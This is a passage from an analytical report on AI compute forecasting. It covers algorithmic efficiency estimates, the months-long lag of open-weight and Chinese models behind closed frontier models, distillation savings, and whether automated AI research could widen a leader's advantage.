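| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's overall guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catching up with an existing level | 60-fold | not given |

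One reason for the disagreement is poor data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon reach the maximum score on any one test. Most methods also assume that all developers are equally good at a given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption alone could make one estimate up to nine times too high. The studies capture little of the progress in training models to reason, and developers may tune models to do well on tests.

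The numbers also seem too large for the visible changes in design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would imply a roughly million-fold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not so different. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of this gain. In an early example of distillation, a smaller copy of the language model BERT kept 97 percent of its capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original model.

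The figure of 3 used in most calculations of a compute lead is therefore at the low end of recent estimates. It is still reasonable for comparing developers, because some of the higher estimates include savings that a developer can get only after someone else has trained a larger model.

### Which anchors developers may have passed

Cotra stated every anchor for 2020 algorithms, so to compare today's training runs with them, we have to multiply physical compute by the algorithmic progress since then. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the result depends heavily on the yearly rate of that progress.

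| Yearly algorithmic progress since 2020 | The run in 2020 terms | Anchors whose median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold, as in Cotra's medium-horizon case | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | lifetime |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | lifetime |
| 10-fold | 10³² FLOP | lifetime, short horizon |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP | lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

AI has not yet transformed the economy, so each median that developers have passed is some evidence against that anchor, but it doesn't refute the anchor because each estimate spreads its probability over several orders of magnitude. The short-horizon estimate is still untested at threefold a year, but at tenfold, developers have already trained with ten times its median.

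The last row gives a reason not to compound the highest rate over six years. A method that cuts the compute needed to match last year's model by a factor of 60 may not reduce the compute needed to produce an ability that no model has yet, such as transformative AI.

### Horizon lengths and task lengths

Alexander also judges Cotra's horizons by the length of tasks that models can complete. He considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. He also doubts that a horizon of years is necessary, since most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI needs to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development.

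But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, while METR's task length describes what the finished model can do. A model trained mostly on next-word prediction, with a horizon of about a second, may still complete a task that takes a person hours. If so, short-horizon training was enough for that task, which supports the short-horizon anchor.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks that take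 people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four every time. METR had timed people on only five of the 19.

Models do better still when they can easily check their results. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the programs had flaws. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that AIs completed very large software tasks with fairly simple supporting tools.

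Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that task length will remain meaningful beyond a few weeks. Debugging one error is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split a year-long software project into many shorter jobs. If every long project divided cleanly, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. She thinks projects probably won't divide that cleanly, because planning the division can take months. To the extent that they do, a developer would have less need for training with feedback that takes years, and the long-horizon anchor would be too high.

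The choice of horizon affects the forecast date less when growth is fast. The medium- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of about 3,000. Developers would need about nine years to cover that difference at the growth rates in Cotra's model, but only 3.4 years at 10.7-fold growth a year.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

For a follower, the important consequence is how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper. At 3-fold a year from algorithms and 1.3-fold from chips, the rates that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses, the price of training a model of fixed capability falls 3.9-fold every year. A hundredfold fall then takes

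ln 100 / ln 3.9 = 3.4 years

A training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $130 million after one year, $33 million after two years and $5 million after 3.4 years. A few companies can afford $500 million, while thousands of companies and most governments could pay $5 million.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Time for the price to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra and Davidson assumed | 8.8 years |
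| 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The first developer to cross a compute threshold therefore keeps its lead for much less time than Cotra's original inputs imply. With those inputs, a developer with ten times a follower's budget would lead by 2.6 years if the follower's budget also kept growing. At the measured rates, the lead is about one year, or about eight months if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

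Prices fall more slowly for followers that can't learn the leader's methods or whose training runs are too small to gain much from them. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't let a developer surpass the models it learns from. Other improvements don't have this limit. So part of the fall in price depends on a leader continuing to pay for the next model.

A government rule that monitors only the largest clusters will soon miss training runs that produce the capability it was meant to control. If training a certain model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, it took only about 1,000 in 2024.

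### What would show which anchor was right

The most direct test of the forecasts will come if someone builds transformative AI and discloses its training compute. Multiplying that figure by the algorithmic progress since 2020 would give the compute required with 2020 algorithms, which is what Cotra was trying to estimate. But with today's measurements of algorithmic progress, the result could support very different anchors. Suppose the training run takes 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the 2020 requirement was about 6 × 10³² FLOP, which is closest to the genome anchor. If they improved tenfold a year, it was 10³⁸ FLOP, which matches the long-horizon median.

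Researchers could narrow this range now by training models with 2020 methods and data at much larger scales and comparing them with current models. Epoch AI calls for larger experiments of this kind that also measure the gains from better data and from training after the initial run. These experiments would show how much compute it would have taken in 2020 to reach today's abilities, and whether the reduction in compute since then continues to grow with scale.

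Developers hold the information needed to test which horizon is right, namely how long their training tasks are and how well the resulting models do on longer tasks. Shorter horizons become more plausible if models trained on one-hour tasks can manage month-long projects, and longer horizons become more plausible if handling longer tasks requires a matching increase in the length of training tasks.

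Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project that still uses effective compute but bases the estimate on the performance of existing systems. The original version used METR's task lengths to estimate when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The 2026 update adds evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up research. Forecasters can check such a model against new systems every few months, whereas Cotra's highest anchors could gain support only if developers failed for a long time to build transformative AI with less compute.

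## How far developers with less compute have fallen behind

By the earlier formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about a year, or nearly two if new methods save compute only at large scale. In most published measurements, followers are three to eight months behind. They may be getting more out of their chips than the formula assumes, or the tests may overstate their models' capabilities. The main question is whether copying and efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

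Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open-weight model and the companies that release them usually have less compute. But open weights are only a rough proxy for having less compute. Amazon and Meta, two of the richest companies in AI, have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

### Lags on general and specialized tests

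The Epoch Capabilities Index combines an AI system's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is, then assigns each system the ability level that best fits its scores. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that closed models had reached on Epoch's capabilities index. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Sometimes there was no lag, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

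Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day since January 1, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the choice of test changes the estimate by two months.

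Lags in hacking and cyber-defense skills are somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on narrow tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks.

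CAISI (2026), a US government center that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. It had earlier found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

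| Date | What the test covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
| July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
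| September 2026 | Visual reasoning | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

### How long a breakthrough stays exclusive

These lags average over quiet periods and sudden jumps. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, looks at the jumps. It divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a separate set of benchmarks for each, because models eventually reach the top scores on any old benchmark. It measures how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began each era.

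| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | more than a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

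The last era has two starting points because GPT-5.2 scored higher but experts preferred using Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time roughly halves with each era. That fits Opus 4.5 fairly well, but six months is 71 percent of 8.5, not about half. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend, especially when their boundaries were drawn afterward. The study still gives good reason to think followers now copy a new kind of model faster than they did in 2023.

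### Moonshot's Kimi models

How far developers with less compute have fallen behind depends heavily on the test, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. The company announced the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. No earlier open-weight model had as many. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, published by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared that China had caught up.

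scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, disagreed. This pseudonymous analyst got a lag of under two months from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, but about five months from an estimate of K3's score on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strongest there. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

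Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a second Artificial Analysis index, which was designed for comparisons over time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, relied on judgment as well as scores.

| Basis for judging Kimi K3 | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
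| Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time, by Raschka | 95 days |
| Estimated score on Epoch AI's index, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Overall judgment of thezvi | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| FrontierMath, by scaling01 | more than 7 months |

The choice of index also changes the forecast. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's.

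In October, Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company attributes the model's gains to much more reinforcement learning compute (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so it moved up partly by using more compute. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models, including GPT-6 Astra, at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, the top closed models led Kimi by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

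Kimi K3.1 Pro also did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks where models practice attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap in cyber skills has stayed roughly the same since July, although openly available models have become more capable.

### Why the gap may look too small

Much of the difference between lags of two or three months and lags of five or six comes from when they are measured. A lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, then grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, which came 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If no other open-weight model had improved on K3 in between, the lag would have reached 195 days and averaged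 145, or almost five months.

Leaders also have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but selected partners got access only in April, and the similarly capable Fable 5 came out in June. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. If a follower releases its models as soon as they are ready, a four-month lag between releases would mean a lag of nearly eight months between finished models. Such delays can't explain why catch-up times have fallen since the first era, because OpenAI held GPT-4 for longer, 218 days.

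scaling01 used Epoch AI's index to project that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, more than eight months after that model's April launch. Moonshot may have been faster, since its Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the index Raschka used by November 4. But that index may favor Kimi more than Epoch AI's does, so the projection could still be right.

Some developers train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves ordinary work. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better tools. Thezvi points out that Moonshot also ran its tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which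 typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking models by score alone ignores the extra compute needed to run a model that uses more tokens for the same answer.

Cyber tests can overstate how far a developer has fallen behind. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights, so a low score on such a test may partly reflect that decision.

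The true lag is probably longer than the three or four months shown by Epoch AI's general index. The private tests, the cyber results and the stricter version of Epoch AI's method all suggest a lag closer to six months.

### Replicating the leader's methods

A follower can save research compute by learning what worked for somebody else. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because developers can then stop testing other directions. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained its first reasoning model, o1, but some of the developers that followed within months trained theirs with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1.

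A small academic team did something similar in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The academics knew its general design but not the detailed architecture or training methods. Within seven months they had built their own version, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took half as much compute.

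A developer copying a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, even if it understood the method on the day of its release, and the leader would keep improving during that time. In practice, the developer also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still bear most of the cost of research despite copying.

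Epoch AI also looked at economic research on how companies benefit from each other's research. In one study, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor stand-in for model quality, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

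### Distillation and what it saves

Distillation mainly helps developers that are behind, because a stronger model can learn little from a weaker one. In the strict sense, it means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. A company that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, so it collects many answers and trains on those.

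DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The examples total roughly 4 billion tokens, while training a large model from scratch takes trillions. The sizes below count active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
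|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled model with 7 billion active parameters, about a fifth of R1's, kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the two harder tests, AIME and GPQA. The smallest distilled model kept 86 percent on MATH and about a third on AIME. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for the same score by several times on GPQA and by more than a hundred times on MATH. Testing only easy mathematics would therefore greatly overestimate how much a follower gains from distillation.

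Epoch AI infers from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, but mini models often do worse at recalling facts. The savings in these examples are in tokens and parameters, which don't convert neatly into compute.

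Distillation has other limits. A small model has limited capacity, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Learning to reason well across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the runs. A follower also can't distill a model that the leader doesn't let outsiders use.

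Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It alleges MiniMax alone had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. At perhaps 10,000 tokens each, those would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment. Epoch AI agrees with the researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. The accusation comes from a competitor. Even if it is accurate, nobody outside these companies knows how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

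Other evidence of distillation is weaker. Some researchers compare models' characteristic words and phrases to guess which models were trained on others' outputs. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but people have also suggested that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data. The security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. Opus 4.8 had been out for only 19 days when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so it could have contributed to at most the last stage of training.

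### Whether the savings add up to tenfold

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that replication and distillation narrow a tenfold compute gap but probably don't close it. It sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to invent better methods faster, and it thinks replicating others' methods helps both sides. Only distillation clearly favors developers who are behind, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. It holds this view weakly and acknowledges that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could overturn it.

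The measured lags offer a rough check on the earlier formula, which can be rearranged as R = gᵗ. Here R is the ratio of the leader's effective compute to a follower's that would produce a lag of t years when effective compute grows g-fold a year. If followers have a tenth of the leader's compute but their lag implies a ratio below 10, they have made up the difference in some other way.

| Lag | Implied ratio if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Implied ratio if algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
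|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 8 months | 4.9 | 11 |

At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, a six-month lag implies that followers make up about a factor of three, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion well. At the faster rate, a tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about eight months even if followers copied nothing, and that would be enough to explain the longest measured lags.

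A comparison of two individual models gives a similar result. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 and trained it with about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, which is well within the margin of error. General algorithmic progress over that time explains a factor of 1.7 to 3 of the compute gap. Distillation, copied methods and Moonshot's own efficiency would have to explain the remaining factor of about four to seven. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so this comparison is only rough.

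### Developers with large budgets that trailed

Several of the developers with the most compute have not always led, so compute does not decide everything. xAI is the clearest case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the model's compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. By December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. The formula gives a lag of two years for a compute gap that large, but the actual lag was five months.

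Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. On release, Grok 4 was still slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 on the index. Heavy spending took xAI to the frontier, but its methods were not good enough to keep it there. It has since rented much of its computing power to Anthropic.

Meta fell behind in 2025 for a different reason. It had plenty of chips but did not use them for the models it released. It had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, took only 2.2 × 10²⁴, a seventeenth as much. Meta also reportedly discussed abandoning the larger Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model. After a hiring spree, it partly recovered in April 2026, when it released the closed model Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index when the best available model had about 158. But in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro outranked Meta's newer Muse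 Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

Amazon is the biggest spender on data centers, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a far smaller company, was about three months ahead of Ergo.

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but in July 2026 scaling01 found it behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI describes this as the closest Google has come to the frontier since February. Google DeepMind attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's explanation doesn't separate the effects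 of the two.

These cases count against the idea that buying the most chips is enough to lead, but less against the view that compute keeps a group of rich developers ahead of everyone else. Meta and Google were each able to recover much of their lost ground within about a year because they already had the chips. A developer with a tenth of the compute would find it harder to recover from a failed generation of models.

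### What would separate the two views

The steady lag does not establish that large compute budgets preserve a lead, because it has at least two possible explanations. One is that the compute gap has been fairly steady too, since the formula predicts a roughly constant lag when the compute ratio is roughly constant. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in overall compute between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. The gap in training compute, however, has grown somewhat. The other explanation is that followers copy each advance about half a year later, however much compute they have.

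A steady lag also doesn't refute the argument that diminishing returns will make leads fade, because that argument is about a follower with a fixed budget, and actual followers have been raising theirs.

Distinguishing between these explanations requires a case in which the compute ratio changed. One occurred in mid-2024, when open-weight developers caught up with the closed frontier. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 1.4 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for its closest rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag disappeared when the compute gap did, as the formula predicts. But this is only one case, and closed developers were working on cheaper models and on reasoning at the time.

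The next few years may provide a better test, as American data centers grow and chip controls tighten. Suppose the leaders' compute advantage rises from tenfold to thirtyfold. If compute determines the lag, it should grow from six months to about eleven and a half. If copying determines it, the lag should stay near six months. But leaders may also withhold more of their models, which would slow distillation and lengthen the lag even if the compute gap stayed the same.

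The most informative comparison would therefore be among Chinese developers after February 2027, when overseas data centers will need licenses to keep serving them. Some developers will probably lose much of their rented compute while others keep theirs, but all of them will be able to study the same released American models. If the developers that lose compute fall further behind on private tests than the others, compute is determining how fast they progress. If both groups stay about as close to the frontier as before, copying matters more than Epoch AI thinks.

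## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the lead

Followers' models now trail the best models by three to eight months. If AI systems took over AI research, the same lag in months could become a much larger gap in ability. The leader would have better AI researchers and more chips to run them on. These AI researchers would build a stronger model, which would do better research, while the follower still lacked a model good enough to start this process.

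Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI takes over its research, and its progress then runs at ten times the usual pace. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. If effective compute normally grows 10.7-fold a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 1.8-fold to about 370-fold.

The earlier formula, t = ln R / ln g, seems to imply the opposite. It holds the leader's advantage R fixed and applies the same growth g to both sides. If that shared progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lag would shrink to nine days, although the leader's advantage would still be 1.8-fold. Automated research therefore widens the lead only if the leader can keep its improvements to itself, so that the follower has to rediscover them.

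Even then, the wider gap may not last. Suppose the leader's fast period ends after a year, and the follower goes through the same fast year three months later. The gap would reach 30 months of ordinary progress, then fall back to three months once the follower had finished. The lead would be durable only if the acceleration continued or the leader used its temporary advantage to stop others from catching up.

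### Whether software progress can sustain itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. It calls this a software intelligence explosion, where software means algorithms, training data and everything else except the chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems doing research, but each further improvement is harder to find.

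They illustrate this with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress would become infinitely fast eight months after the start, although physical limits would stop it first.

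The variable r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The value of r also determines what happens to a three-month lead. Suppose software takes 30 days to double just after a developer automates its research, and both developers have the same number of chips. With r at 0.7, the leader's software is about five times as good as the follower's when the follower automates, but less than twice as good seven months later. With r at 3, all the leader's further doublings would fit into 81 days, so it would reach the physical limits before the follower had automated its research.

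Historical estimates fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson cite 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. They raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out new abilities and some gains from how people use a finished model. But past researchers had more compute every year and may have found new methods only because of it. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 if chips are held constant, so either a fizzle or an explosion could follow.

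### How much progress in one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a later Forethought paper, gives rough probabilities for the speed of such an explosion. The starting point is when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labor, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. Many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and they still have to share the same chips.

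Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also estimate that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits. They repeatedly drew values from these ranges and simulated the result with compute held constant.

| Total progress, at recent rates | Time it takes | Probability | Average pace | What a three-month lead becomes at that pace |
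|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | about 60% | 3 times | 9 months of ordinary progress |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | about 40% | 9 times | 27 months |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | about 20% | 10 times | 30 months |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | about 10% | 30 times | 90 months |

A tenfold pace for a whole year is therefore unlikely on these estimates. But a few months of very fast progress would be enough to turn a three-month lead into a large gap, and the paper puts the probability of a ninefold pace over four months at about 40 percent. That pace would produce three years of progress in those four months, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about the distance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

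Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Their estimate of the limit on software is mostly guesswork. They leave out new chips, which would make progress faster, and they assume that nobody slows down to check whether the new systems are safe. Their probabilities also apply only once AI research is fully automated, which may never happen.

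### Why new factories would spread power

A leader can keep a software explosion inside its own data centers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares software explosions with those that also need better chips or more chip factories.

| What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
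| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Producing new chips, many months | about 75% | Also the companies that design and make chips |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories, years | about 90% | Also countries with strong mining, construction and energy industries |

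If better software is enough to keep AI advancing, the leader needs no new suppliers, and its rivals have no time to build more data centers. Whoever owns the most chips when AI research becomes automated can run the most automated researchers, and power might end up with one country or even one company. This would most likely happen in the United States, because it has most of the chips and leading developers.

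If progress also requires better chips, the leader depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could bargain for a share of the benefits or supply its rivals too. Building new factories would involve still more countries, and China and the Gulf states could do well because they can build quickly. The years of construction would also give followers time to catch up in software.

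On these estimates, the type of explosion most likely to accelerate would also spread power most widely. The probabilities are very rough and exclude the effects of regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues also describe a mixed scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold within months and then stalls until better chips arrive. The leader would be far ahead for a while, but followers could close much of the gap before those chips arrive.

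### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a shortage of experiments is what limits progress, adding a million AI researchers might achieve very little. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. The formula behind the two conflicting results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is

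research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labor, human or AI.
- γ is the weight of compute relative to labor.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Plenty of labor can make up for scarce compute when σ is above 1, but scarce compute caps research effort when σ is below 1. Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, and a developer gets a thousand times as much labor with no extra research compute.

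| Elasticity of substitution σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | no change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how much compute per researcher OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58.

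But frontier models were also growing, so each realistic experiment took more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

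Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to guess some of the wages and which chips each company used.

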